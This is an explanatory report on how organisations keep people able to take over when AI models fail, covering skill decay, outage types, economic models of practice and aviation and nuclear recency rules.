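# Keeping people able to take over when AI models fail

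## What a manual fallback is and how models fail

A manual fallback is the people, tools and procedures that keep a task going when the system that normally does it is out of use. Examples include a hospital's paper charts for use in a computer failure and an airline's pilots who can land without the autopilot. Manual fallbacks are now relevant to offices too, because organisations have begun to give work to learned models, which are software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules their designers wrote. The best-known learned models are the language models behind chatbots and coding assistants.

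Organisations that rely on learned models usually say that people will step in if the model fails. Some laws rest on the same assumption. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires human oversight of high-risk systems, including the ability to intervene and override. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that such frameworks do little to address whether overseers can realistically do this.

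Takeover is the moment and process in which a person takes back control from an automated system. It does not have to restore the full service. Many organisations plan a degraded mode, in which a service runs at lower speed, volume or scope while its normal system is unavailable. A bank in degraded mode might process urgent payments by hand and leave the rest until the next day.

### How much work runs through models

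Software companies publish some of the clearest figures on present reliance on AI, though they are reporting on themselves. In April 2026 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2026), said in *Cloud Next '26* that 75% of the company's new code was generated by AI and approved by engineers, up from 50% the previous autumn. By October he was calling that number "meaningless" because AI now influenced every part of the code that Google touches, according to Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's Claude models accounted for more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025.

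Anthropic has also tried to measure how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads", meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. The share was 26% in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Claude worked fully autonomously in none of the areas measured. These results deserve some caution because Claude itself examined how staff and models had done the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese-language news report.

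Programmers outside the leading AI companies rely on AI less. Fortune (2026) cites a study in *Science* that found AI wrote about 29% of the Python functions that American programmers put on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code.

These shares suggest that some engineers rarely try to do the work unaided, but they don't measure whether engineers still could. Anthropic reports that its staff correct Claude or take over from it mid-task less and less often, and quotes one employee who had written no code for about five months. Another described "days where everything breaks and I don't understand why".

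### What a fallback needs

Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, analyse a firm whose workers are the fallback when AI fails, is unavailable or is given a case outside its domain. They distinguish a system's capability, which is how good its output is when it works, from its reliability, which is how often it works. They express a worker's skill on the same scale as capability, as the share of a standard workload that the worker completes correctly without help.

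Suppose a model correctly completes 90% of a day's work and one person working alone completes 40%. If the model fails and that person takes over, output falls by more than half. A more reliable model would make such days less common, but the person would still complete only 40% of the work on them.

Skill is only one of the things that the takeover depends on.

- People with the skill. They must be able to do the task now, which is a stricter condition than having done it once. Regulators in aviation and nuclear power therefore set a practice floor, a minimum amount of recent hands-on work or testing that a person must have to remain qualified.
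- Enough of them. A team sized for work with a model is too small for the same work without one. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff at Anthropic, the median respondent claimed about four times the output that he or she would manage without any AI. Taken at face value, that implies about a quarter of normal output on a day without models. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat smaller.
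- Current information. Whoever takes over must know which cases are finished, which are half done and what has changed since morning.
- Working tools. If the only screen that displays the case files belongs to the failed system, skilled staff can do little. Shared logins and access keys can fail along with the model.
- Authority. A clerk who can see that a credit model has gone wrong, but may not approve a loan alone, cannot keep the service running.
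- Time. How much there is varies enormously between trades.

The car and banking industries each have their own terms for the last of these. In a conditionally automated vehicle, the fallback-ready user need not watch the road but must take over, possibly within seconds, when the system issues a request. If nobody does, the vehicle may be able to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state. Financial firms use an impact tolerance, which is the longest or largest disruption to an important service that the firm says it can allow. A payments team may have hours to take over.

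### Three ways in which people lose the ability to take over

Skill decay is the loss of a skill a person once had, through lack of practice. For example, a payroll clerk might once have worked out overtime and tax by hand. If her office then relies on a learned model for three years and the model stops working, she may find that she no longer remembers the rules for part-time staff. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, calls this de-skilling and describes it as the easiest skill harm to treat in principle, because the remedy is to restore the practice that the system displaced. It is also comparatively easy to detect, because the person's earlier assessments showed competence.

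Her younger colleague joined after the model arrived and has never worked out a payslip. His problem is called never-skilling. He did not learn the skill because the system did the work people used to learn it from. His employer has no earlier test result to compare him against, so it cannot notice a decline. A refresher course will not help him either, because he never had the skill. *Insuring the Fallback* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI failures, treats skill loss in experienced staff separately from impaired learning in novices because evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

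The office supervisor knows the rules. But she has spent the morning approving the model's results without keeping track of them, and when the model stops at eleven, she cannot tell which payslips are correct or whose contract changed this month. This is the out-of-the-loop problem, in which someone who was not following the situation takes over poorly, even if their skills are intact. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes how operators become passive supervisors and lose the situational awareness they need to spot anomalies and step in. Programmers who oversee coding agents, which are models that carry out many steps on their own, have the same problem. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which such programmers became "cognitively distant from the code they must review".

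An employer who confuses these problems will choose the wrong remedy. A written test would reveal the clerk's and the trainee's problems, but the supervisor would pass it. She needs a better view of the work in progress, time to catch up before she must act, or a more active part in the work while the model is running. One person can also have more than one of these problems at once. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that better automation erodes skill and awareness together.

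### Four ways in which a model stops being usable

An announced outage is the simplest case. The service returns errors, so everybody knows it has failed and the fallback can start at once. The fallback needs enough staff who can work quickly and pick up half-finished work. ITPro's *What does disaster recovery look like in an AI-centric world?* describes overlapping disruptions of about two to three hours to services from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in early September 2026. Customers cannot restore a model that someone else hosts. They can keep copies of their prompts and outputs, but Johnny Yu, an analyst at the research firm IDC, told ITPro that as far as he knew nobody could simply transfer the state of a conversation to another model. A firm can prepare a second model, cut back functions or return to manual work, and should test whichever it chooses. Switching to a second model is the least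 disruptive option, unless both providers are down at the same time.

A silent fall in quality is harder to notice, because the model keeps producing answers at its usual speed, and nobody takes over until somebody sees that the answers are worse. In spring 2026 users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, complained for weeks about poor results. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* eventually traced the complaints to three separate changes, all resolved by 20 April. The underlying models had not changed. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), the changes had reached different groups of users at different times, so symptoms varied widely between users. The developer Simon Willison (2026), in a post also titled *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, singles out a bug that kept deleting the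 assistant's earlier reasoning, which made it seem forgetful and repetitive. LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) reports that many users assumed the fault was their own.

The signs that people commonly use to judge a model's work don't reliably show when it is failing. Mitchell and colleagues collect studies in which users took fluent style or the presence of citations as marks of accuracy, and in which experienced developers assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Output can keep all of these features while its quality falls. An organisation therefore needs a check that does not depend on the model's own output, such as a set of cases with known answers or a regular sample that staff work through by hand. It also needs someone with the authority to switch the model off on suspicion of a fault. Once the fault is confirmed, staff must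 do the new work and also go back over whatever the model produced while it was failing. Skill decay makes both jobs harder, and it also makes staff less likely to notice that a model is doing the work badly.

A model that is running normally can also meet a case outside its training, such as an ambiguous road layout or a claim that falls under a law passed last week. Only that case needs a person, but it is likely to be difficult. Singh and colleagues give the example of Waymo's driverless cars, which call a remote specialist for guidance when the road is unclear. This works because the car's system flags its own difficulty. A language model may instead return a confident answer, and then the failure is silent too. The person who receives the case needs deep skill and enough context to take over partway through. The case may also be unfamiliar to that person, and Mitchell and colleagues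 observe that experts over-rely on AI especially in matters slightly outside their expertise, such as when a programmer works in a new language.

Unlike an outage, withdrawal by the provider is permanent. The provider may retire the model, end the contract or go out of business. The organisation may have months of notice, so speed matters less, but staff who can cover three hours on overtime cannot do so for a year. Banks prepare for this with an exit plan, a documented and tested way of leaving a supplier without interrupting an important service. If no replacement model is available, the organisation needs permanent staff and a way to train them. *AI Debris* (2026) warns that organisations often expect the old capabilities to return by themselves once a system is gone, and may instead find that they lack skilled people and have lost knowledge nobody wrote down. The paper's argument is conceptual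 and draws on research into earlier kinds of automation.

Whatever the cause, the fallback continues after the service returns. A learned model can produce different outputs from the same input, so Yu advises firms to check its work for a while after recovery, which also requires someone competent.

### How learned models differ from autopilots

An autopilot holds an altitude by following rules that engineers wrote. Its manual lists the modes, and the crew has a procedure for the loss of each. With a learned model, people may have no such rules to revert to. Its way of reaching a decision exists only in the trained software, and the office procedure it replaced may be years out of date. The developer also cannot list everything that might go wrong. Mitchell and colleagues argue that no such list is possible for AI agents, which work flexibly across many tasks without step-by-step instructions.

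Model failures can also affect many firms at once, because thousands may send their work to the same outside provider. One fault can leave all of them without their normal system in the same hour, when each is looking for extra staff. An autopilot failure is usually more contained, since each aircraft carries its own and the rest of the fleet can keep flying.

Providers also often change their models and the software around them, sometimes without a visible sign. Willison records that in August 2025 an update to Anthropic's serving software lowered the quality of some Claude Opus 4.1 responses for 56.5 hours, while the model name stayed the same. After a change like this, what staff have learned about where a model tends to go wrong may no longer be accurate.

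Learned models also differ from older control systems in the work they do. A control system keeps a measurable quantity near a target, such as altitude, which a pilot can read from the altimeter. Learned models do control tasks too, in cars for instance, but they also draft contracts, assess claims and write code. These outputs often have no single correct answer to check against, so two competent people may disagree about whether the model has failed and whether the human substitute is doing any better. But judgement work usually allows more time for a takeover than flying does. These are differences of degree, since older control systems also had confusing modes and faults that went unnoticed.

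Much of the best evidence on manual fallback comes from those older systems. Researchers have studied pilots, reactor operators and drivers for decades, but research on office workers who lose access to a language model is only a few years old. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarizes the field evidence that people become less capable without AI after working with it as one contested observational study of doctors who perform colonoscopies, a precedent from aviation, and a set of small or correlational findings. It contrasts this with a large body of pooled results from earlier technologies that suggests the opposite. The older research should apply best to questions about people, such as how fast an unused skill fades or how long an inattentive person needs to catch up. It is a weaker guide to whether a claims assessor will notice that a fluent, plausible assessment is wrong.

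## Models of why better automation can weaken the fallback

The worry that good automation leaves people unable to take over is older than learned models. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explained it for industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. The paper's argument contains no equations, but in 2026 researchers in economics and management turned parts of it into mathematical models in which somebody decides how much practice workers get. These models can show whether skill loss follows from a given set of assumptions, but not how large the loss is in a real office, because the researchers chose the numbers for illustration.

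### Bainbridge's ironies

Automating a plant leaves its operator with two jobs, monitoring the automatic system and, if it fails, taking over or calling someone more experienced. Bainbridge argued that both jobs need someone who has been running the plant by hand, which operators stop doing once it is automated.

An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and makes the output swing around the target. These physical skills deteriorate without use, so an operator who has only monitored the process for years may have become a beginner. He will struggle to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from his own clumsy correction. He will also probably be taking over because something has gone wrong, so he needs more skill than the daily work used to require.

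Knowledge of the process fades as well. People recall what they use often, and Bainbridge thought that they learn how a plant behaves only by acting on it and seeing the result. They retain little from classroom teaching without practical exercises. She reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of supervisors who had once run them manually, and that later generations of operators could not be expected to have those skills. A firm that tests its fallback soon after automating is therefore testing people who trained under the old system. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* applies the same argument to AI, holding that today's experts direct the tools well because they spent careers building the judgement that newcomers can now skip.

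Monitoring an automated system is no easier than taking over from it. After about half an hour, even a highly motivated person can no longer keep effective visual attention on a display where almost nothing happens. An alarm can replace this monitoring, but somebody must then notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. If a plant installed a computer because it makes better decisions than the operators, they have no sound basis for judging those decisions.

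Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them simulator practice if that was impossible. But a simulator can't be programmed with faults that nobody has thought of. She described it as perhaps the final irony that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the most spending on training, because only plants with frequent alarms give operators plenty of practice during normal work. Three decades later, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviewed case studies from three fields and found that technology had become faster and more reliable but that the ironies remained.

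### A firm that chooses who stays in practice

In Bainbridge's account, skill loss is a side effect that designers overlook. Singh and colleagues treat it as the result of a firm's choice. Their model runs over two periods and has four main variables:

- *s* is the worker's unaided skill, as a share of a standard workload.
- *α* is the AI's capability, on the same scale.
- *π* is the probability that the AI fails, so its reliability is 1 − *π*.
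- *h* is engagement, the extent to which the firm routes work through the worker, from 0 to 1.

The analysis covers workers who are less productive than the AI. When the AI works, output is *α* − *δh*(*α* − *s*), where *h* is the worker's engagement and *δ* measures how much that engagement changes the result. More engagement therefore lowers output today. When the AI fails, output is *s*.

Engagement pays off through the worker's later skill, which changes between periods by

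(1 − *π*) × [*h*(*φπ* + *γ*) − *γ*] × (*α* − *s*)

Here *φ* is the rate of learning and *γ* is the rate of erosion. Skill holds steady when *h* equals *γ*/(*φπ* + *γ*). In one of the paper's illustrations, *φ* is 0.5, *γ* is 0.3 and the AI fails 45% of the time, so the break-even level of engagement is 57%. If the AI failed only 5% of the time, the same formula would give 92%. In this model people get practice from the AI's failures, so when the AI is more reliable, they need more deliberate involvement to maintain their skill.

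A firm with no rival for its workers has less reason to provide that involvement as the automation becomes more reliable. It involves no one in the second period, because there is no later period in which their skill could be useful. In the first period, it weighs lost output and higher future wages against a better fallback. Its best choice is to set a single target level of skill and involve each worker just enough to reach it. Workers who would stay above the target without practice get no involvement. The least skilled get the most, because they have the most room to grow and because raising their skill adds less to the wage bill than raising the skill of someone already well paid.

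The target can be as low as about a quarter of the standard workload under the paper's illustrative values, although the AI completes 60% when it works. Those values include a 35% chance that the AI fails in the second period. If that chance fell below about 10% and everything else stayed the same, the firm would engage no one. Making the AI more capable would not lower the target, because how well the AI works does not change what the firm needs when it fails.

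Worker mobility can reverse which workers get practice. Singh and colleagues add a second, identical firm that pays the same wages, so workers choose between the two based on the skills each job will build. Firms can then recruit workers by engaging them in the work. Engaging those just below the AI's level reduces output the least, and these workers gain the most because wages rise more steeply at higher skill levels. A firm may therefore engage its strongest workers and leave the weakest without practice.

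The reversal happens only if workers care enough about future skill when they choose an employer, and the proof covers only an upper band of skill levels in the final period. If workers respond weakly, mobility reduces engagement, because a firm that trains someone may lose that person to its rival. In one simulated case, one firm trains its workers fully and earns 7.465 per worker, while the other trains nobody, draws on the same pool of skilled people and earns 7.732.

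### People who check work alongside a machine

Many fallback staff also work alongside the automation while it is running. In *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, Gan and Gan (2026) model people who review work with the help of an automated checker, such as engineers who examine changes to a software service. The engineers' judgement adds to the checker's evidence while it is running, and they have to find the errors without it when it is interrupted.

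The first step is to measure how well they do this. Someone who rejects everything catches every error, so the share of errors caught means little without the share of false alarms. Signal detection theory combines the two in a sensitivity index, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"). Suppose every change to the software arouses some degree of suspicion in a reviewer. Among sound changes the suspicion follows a bell curve, and among faulty ones it follows a bell curve of the same width with a higher average. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is

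d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve.

If reviewers are allowed to wrongly flag 5% of sound changes, their threshold for flagging must be 1.645 standard deviations above the average sound change. To catch 90% of errors, the average faulty change must be 1.282 standard deviations above that threshold. The required d′ is the sum of these two distances, which is 2.926 when calculated from unrounded values.

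Gan and Gan then assume that the d′² values of independent sources of evidence add. The total is the sum of what untrained people would contribute, the staff's trained skill, and the checker's contribution. Untrained people contribute 0.25 in the simulation. To catch 90% of errors without the checker, staff need a d′ of 2.926, so their trained skill must be 2.926² − 0.25, or 8.31.

That skill shrinks by 15% each period unless practice or training replaces it. The organisation pays for the amounts of practice and training that minimise the combined cost of upkeep and missed errors. It foresees the decay and bears all the harm, so neither complacency nor shifted blame explains its choices. The checker is down 20% of the time, in spells averaging about eight periods. The table gives simulated results for three checkers, each of which fails after working for a long time. The false-alarm rate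 is 5% throughout.

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Trained skill | Errors caught with checker | Caught when it first fails | Caught ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 31% | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strongest | 0% | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

The strongest checker catches so many errors that a more skilled reviewer would add little. Practice therefore brings too little benefit to justify it while the checker works, and interruptions are too rare for the benefit during them to change that. When this checker stops, staff catch 21.5% of errors, not far above the 12.6% that untrained people would catch. They regain most of the lost skill within ten periods because retraining starts immediately.

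Over a long simulated history, the organisation still does better on average with the strongest checker, missing 8.8% of errors compared with 15.0% with the weakest. During interruptions it does worse with the strongest checker, missing 41.3% compared with 23.0%. These averages assume that errors are equally common whether or not the checker works. A botched software update could break the checker and introduce errors at the same time, which would make the weak fallback more harmful.

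#### The price of a minimum standard

An organisation could instead require its staff to be able to catch at least 50% of errors whenever the checker fails. With the two weaker checkers, this detection floor adds no cost, because the cheapest plan already meets it. With the strongest, it raises the cost per period from 0.701 to 0.807, or about 15%. In this simulation, the strongest checker with this moderate fallback is still much cheaper than the middle checker, which costs 1.203 per period from the same starting level of skill.

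Reviewers can also catch more errors during an interruption by accepting more false alarms. If the strongest checker fails and reviewers whose skills it has depleted flag 20% of sound changes instead of 5%, they catch 50.6% of errors. The skill needed to catch 90% falls from 8.31 to 4.26. But staff would have to clear 200 false alarms instead of 50 for every 1,000 sound changes, without their usual tool, so this approach suits work that can wait.

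#### Why a promise to retrain is not enough

In the simulation, new training takes effect in the next period. Gan and Gan use a separate calculation for training that takes longer. Suppose staff need a skill level of 1, lose 10% of their skill each period, and get no benefit from new training until four periods after the interruption begins. If they start at 1, their skill falls to 0.90 in the second period, 0.81 in the third and 0.729 in the fourth. To still have 1 in the fourth period, they must start with 1/0.9³, or about 1.372.

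At the simulation's loss rate of 15%, the same lag would require a starting level of 1.63. An organisation needs fewer reserves if trainees are already due to qualify during the gap, or if working by hand restores skill during the interruption. The calculation does not depend on why staff lost practice, and an organisation can use it without accepting the rest of the model.

### The augmentation trap

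In Gan and Gan's main simulation, the organisation bears all the harm from errors it misses. When it bears only 30% of the harm and uses the middle checker, it keeps so little skill that staff catch 23% of errors when an interruption begins, down from 50%. *The Augmentation Trap* (Caosun and Aral, 2026) examines a related conflict between a manager who decides how much AI a worker uses and the worker whose skill is at stake.

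In this model, a worker's skill drifts towards a share of their potential equal to the share of work they do without AI. An analyst who uses AI for half the work ends up with half the skill they could have had. Part of the tool's benefit is the same for every user, and the rest grows with the user's skill. Returns diminish as usage rises, because people hand over the easiest tasks first.

One of the paper's examples is a tool that helps novices and veterans equally. Suppose its raw contribution is 1, the same as the worker's full unaided output. With the paper's other values, the best policy is to give AI one-eighth of the work. Output rises by about 11% at first, then declines as skill fades and settles about 1.6% below its original level. Caosun and Aral call this steady-state loss. A person who foresees this loss may still accept it, because the gains come first. The fallback weakens more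 than output does, since unaided skill ends up 12.5% lower.

The augmentation trap occurs when AI leaves a worker with lower lifetime welfare than they would have had without it. In this model, workers who set their own usage never fall into the trap, because they could have chosen no AI. It can arise when a manager with a shorter horizon sets usage, or when the firm ignores the value workers place on their skill outside the job. In one example, a manager who expects to stay three years chooses AI usage of 0.26, whereas a worker planning a ten-year career would choose 0.14. The worker's long-run skill is 0.75 of potential under the manager's choice and 0.86 under the worker's own. The firm could not foresee the trap from sales or output figures, because AI raises output at first whether its long-run effect is good or bad. Caosun and Aral recommend periodic tests without AI.

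*The Capability Transfer* (2026) extends the trap to whole organisations. The manager saves on wages now, but the organisation later lacks the experienced people it needs when it has to adapt. In each of the paper's calibrations without apprenticeships, the savings looked more than ten times as large as the measurable cost when valued over the manager's time horizon.

The AI in Caosun and Aral's model never fails, so the model shows skill loss without considering outages or the harm they would cause. Adding failures would give the decision-maker a reason to preserve more skill, as it does for the firm in Singh and colleagues' model.

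### Where the models disagree

The models conflict on which workers end up out of practice. In Singh and colleagues' model, a single firm concentrates practice on its weakest workers. In Caosun and Aral's, by contrast, a tool that replaces judgement can leave less skilled workers with no skill at all, because they gain most from it and use it most, while experienced colleagues barely use it and reach their full potential. For a worker on the border between these two outcomes, a small difference in the manager's planning horizon can decide which one occurs.

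The models conflict partly because they represent forgetting differently. In Singh and colleagues' model, workers lose skill in proportion to how far they fall short of the AI, and those at or above its level lose none. In Caosun and Aral's model, workers lose skill in proportion to how much they have, so experts lose the most. This second model is closer to Bainbridge's description of a once-experienced operator who has become a beginner.

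The models also differ on what a more capable tool does. In Singh and colleagues' model, it makes no difference to the single firm, because skill is useful only when the AI fails. In Gan and Gan's, it reduces practice, because people and the checker provide the same kind of evidence. In Caosun and Aral's, a tool that rewards the user's expertise is more likely to leave workers better off in the long run. To apply these models, an organisation needs to know which kind of tool it has.

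### The assumptions behind the results

Gan and Gan's main result requires skill to substitute for the checker, so that each extra unit of skill matters less as the checker improves. In their equations, this condition always holds at a 5% false-alarm rate, but it can fail under stricter limits if the checker is weak. It can also fail if experts benefit more from a good checker than novices do. An organisation can test this by scoring staff with and without the checker. If the checker raises scores more for people who are better unaided, the result may not apply. The equations also don't apply if people and the checker tend to miss the same errors.

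The loss rates of 10% and 15% are also assumptions, chosen for illustration, and a "period" has no fixed length. Research that Gan and Gan cite finds that unused cognitive skills fade faster than physical ones, so no single rate will fit every job. The rate is also hard to measure. Testing staff on 100 faulty and 100 sound cases gives an estimate of squared d′ with a standard error of about 0.8, but staff in the middle row of the table would lose only 0.37 in a period without practice. One test could show that staff are far below a 90% target, but comparing two consecutive tests would not reliably reveal the decline. To detect it, the organisation would need more cases, longer gaps between tests or results pooled across many people.

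At every interruption in the simulation, the organisation knows at once that its checker has failed and begins to retrain. If quality fell unnoticed, retraining would start late. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously" for this reason. Gan and Gan propose testing the checker regularly on fresh cases with known answers. Their reserve calculation applies only once somebody recognises the failure.

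The assumption most open to challenge is that using AI erodes skill. Caosun and Aral's model excludes tools that teach their users and omits new skills such as judging AI output. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites pooled analyses of 79 and 54 classroom studies in which calculator use improved pupils' operational and problem-solving skills. Those pupils were still learning mathematics, so the studies are better evidence that tools need not stop people learning a skill than that trained staff keep skills they no longer practise. By contrast, an observational study found that doctors who had routinely used AI in colonoscopies detected fewer growths when working without it, but the study cannot show that lost skill was the cause.

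Both papers propose experiments that could distinguish between the explanations. Gan and Gan would give a checking tool to teams in random order, record how much each team practises, and periodically test everyone without the tool. A separately randomised training programme would show whether replacing the lost practice prevents a decline. Caosun and Aral would vary how intensively people within a firm use AI and measure their unaided performance every six months. If unaided performance held steady despite less practice, the skill decay these models rely on would be weak for that task.

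## Practice rules for pilots and reactor operators

In the models above, a firm or manager decides how much practice people get. Aviation and nuclear regulators limit that choice by setting a minimum. Their documents show what they require or recommend, but not whether someone who meets those standards could take over in an emergency. Regulations are binding on airlines, whereas safety bulletins and advisory circulars only make recommendations.

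### Three takeoffs and landings in 90 days

Section 121.439 of the Code of Federal Regulations bars American airlines from using pilots who have made fewer than three takeoffs and landings in the type of aircraft they will fly within the preceding 90 days. Pilots can make these in an approved full flight simulator, but qualified people must fill every required crew seat, and the crew must run the session like a normal flight, without using the feature that moves the simulated aircraft to a new position.

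Nothing in the section requires a pilot to fly any of the three takeoffs and landings by hand. The parallel rule for captains on commuter and charter flights, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Pilot qualifications* section, is worded more strictly and counts only takeoffs and landings in which the captain was "the sole manipulator of the flight controls". Even this phrase seems mainly to establish who was flying.

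Most airline pilots probably meet the 90-day rule by hand anyway. According to *Flightpath Management* (2022), an advisory circular from the Federal Aviation Administration, pilots on average control the aircraft manually for only a small part of each flight, usually takeoff and landing. The rule requires little flying compared with the amount they do. King, in *Hands on*, a column for aircraft owners, writes that an airline pilot flies perhaps 700 to 900 hours a year. That is roughly 170 to 220 hours in 90 days, and three short flights in that time could satisfy the rule.

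Some pilots still fall short of the recency requirement. Relief pilots on long flights get fewer chances to take off and land. Flying's *Do airline crews have the same recency requirements as GA pilots?* describes regaining landing experience in a simulator as a routine chore for them that many domestic pilots also faced during the pandemic.

A pilot who has not stayed current must make three takeoffs and landings under the supervision of a check pilot. These must include a takeoff with a simulated failure of the most critical engine, an instrument approach to the lowest limits that the airline may use, and a landing to a full stop. The check pilot must certify that the pilot is proficient and may require further manoeuvres. This is harder than staying current, which requires neither a simulated engine failure nor a check pilot.

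The law requires airlines to include manual flying in pilots' mandatory training. The FAA lists ten required manual manoeuvres, including recovery from a stall, recovery from a bounced landing, and flight without reliable airspeed readings. Pilots must also fly a departure and an arrival by hand. These requirements specify manoeuvres but not a total number of hours.

### Two accidents

Investigators of the Air France Flight 447 crash found gaps in training that a count of recent landings would not reveal. In June 2009 the Airbus A330 was crossing the Atlantic on autopilot when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the pilot who took over raised the nose until the aircraft stalled. The crew never recognised the stall, and all 228 people aboard died. In its 2012 report the French investigation agency, the BEA, pointed to the crew's lack of training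 in manual flying and the unreliable-airspeed procedure at high altitude. It recommended regular practice in manually handling the approach to a stall and recovering from one.

In July 2013 the crew of Asiana Flight 214, a Boeing 777, were making a visual approach to San Francisco. The pilot flying unintentionally switched off the automatic control of airspeed, and the crew noticed too late that the aircraft was slowing. It struck a seawall short of the runway, and three of the 307 people aboard died. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded in 2014 that the crew had mismanaged the descent, monitored airspeed poorly and relied too much on automation they did not fully understand. It also found that Asiana's policy emphasised full use of automation and did not encourage manual flying on passenger flights. The board recommended more manual flying, both in training and on passenger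 flights.

The Air France crew had to fly manually in conditions they had never trained for. The Asiana accident was partly an out-of-the-loop problem, because the pilots did not know what the automation was doing. More manual flying could plausibly have helped both crews, but two accidents are too few to show how much pilots need.

### What regulators advise about manual flying

In January 2013, six months before the Asiana accident, the FAA issued Safety Alert for Operators (SAFO) 13002, on manual flying. A SAFO can recommend action but not require it. According to ACT ARC's *Recommendation 16-9*, this one encouraged airlines to include manual flying in training and on ordinary commercial flights.

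In 2016, a federal audit called for stronger FAA oversight of cockpit automation. That same year, ACT ARC, a committee through which the aviation industry advises the FAA on training, proposed more detailed guidance on manual flying. It wanted pilots to practise flying by hand beyond the first 1,000 feet after takeoff and the last 1,000 feet before landing, and to fly a whole departure and arrival by hand at least periodically.

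The FAA based its next alert, *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (SAFO 17007, 2017), on this advice. The alert recommends that airlines treat manual flight as the foundation of other flying skills and assess it in every training course. It also recommends that airlines let pilots practise on commercial flights with various combinations of the autopilot, the automatic throttle and the flight director, a display that shows pilots how to steer. The captain should decide case by case, based on factors such as weather, traffic and the crew's experience.

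The 90-day rule does not require airline pilots to log a fixed number of manual flying hours, and the FAA advises airlines against setting a quota, such as ten hours a month, without scientific evidence. In its earlier proposal, the ACT ARC committee explained that it knew of no current evidence for any specific target and wanted to reopen the question if evidence appeared. The 2022 circular keeps the advice but refers to "validated" scientific evidence.

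That circular, AC 120-123, is longer and more critical of existing habits, but the FAA states that its contents do not have the force of law. It warns that airlines may weaken manual skills by requiring pilots to use automation too often. It recommends a plan for restoring proficiency after short and long absences, and regular time at the controls for pilots in enlarged long-haul crews.

The FAA also doubts that familiar exercises measure skill well. A pilot who has flown the same one-engine approach many times may pass it without being able to handle anything else. The agency suggests adding surprises, such as a visual approach from 20 miles out with no flight director, automatic thrust or guidance from air traffic control. It adds that accident and incident reports show a pattern of manual flying errors during abnormal events, and that these errors stem from weak cognitive skills. Practice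 at moving the controls would not be enough to correct them.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is more cautious about practice with passengers aboard. Its *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), the revised bulletin 2013-05R1, encourages airlines to include manual flying in training and, "when feasible", in line operations. EASA notes that the FAA's circular suggests extensive manual flying on normal flights, but says airlines should first carefully assess the conditions under which pilots may practise. It adds that airlines should describe those conditions in their manuals and use flight data to check whether manual flying makes flights less precise.

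European airlines' policies range from using full automation except during takeoff and landing to encouraging pilots to disconnect it whenever possible below a certain altitude. EASA could have issued a binding safety directive but judged that the concern did not warrant one. Airlines can therefore give their pilots very different amounts of practice without breaking a binding rule on manual flying hours.

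### Shifts and rehearsed failures at nuclear plants

In the United States, section 55.53 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Conditions of licenses*, requires power reactor operators to actively do the job on at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each calendar quarter, a total of 56 or 60 hours. At non-power reactors, such as those used for research, the minimum is four hours per quarter.

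An operator can complete those shifts while the plant runs smoothly, and Bainbridge expected manual skill to fade under those conditions. Section 55.59 of the Code of Federal Regulations addresses this by requiring operators to requalify continually. Each requalification programme lasts up to 24 months, and the next begins immediately after it. Operators must pass a written examination in each programme and an operating test every year.

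The section lists 27 control tasks and plant events for operators to work through, where they apply to the plant's design. Operators do 12 of them every year, including startup, shutdown, manual control of the water supply to the steam generators, and losses of coolant and electrical power. They do the other 15 every two years, including control rods that will not move and failed nuclear instruments. This group also includes the listed event most like a takeover from failed automation, a malfunction in an automatic system that affects the nuclear reaction.

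Operators may use a simulator to practise tasks they do not perform at the plant. Senior operators also get credit for directing someone else to do a task, so they could complete the 27-item list without touching a control. A plant can also replace the list with a programme based on a systematic analysis of the job, if the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) approves.

An operator who falls short of the quarterly minimum must work 40 hours on shift under a qualified operator's direction before resuming the job. The hours must be in the position the operator will fill and include a complete tour of the plant and all the procedures for handing over a shift. A plant representative must certify that the operator has completed these hours and that the operator's qualifications are current. If an operator fails the examination or operating test, the NRC may require more training before the operator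 returns to duty.

#### How inspectors check

The NRC's *Licensed Operator Requalification Program and Licensed Operator Performance* (2025), a manual for its inspectors, combines observation with checks on records. At a typical site, inspectors watch operators in the real control room four times a year, preferably during busy or risky periods such as a startup. They also watch four training or examination sessions. Every two years, a team of at least two spends about a week on site examining the requalification programme. The NRC budgets an average of about 82 hours a year per site for all of this.

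Every two years, inspectors visit the plant to review at least four simulator scenarios and ten individual tasks from the operating test, and to watch the plant's own examiners at work. They check whether the plant repeats test items too often between crews, since later crews could learn the answers from earlier ones. They also review one complete crew's training attendance, examination results and shift records. If any operators have returned after a lapse, inspectors check the supervised hours of at least one of them.

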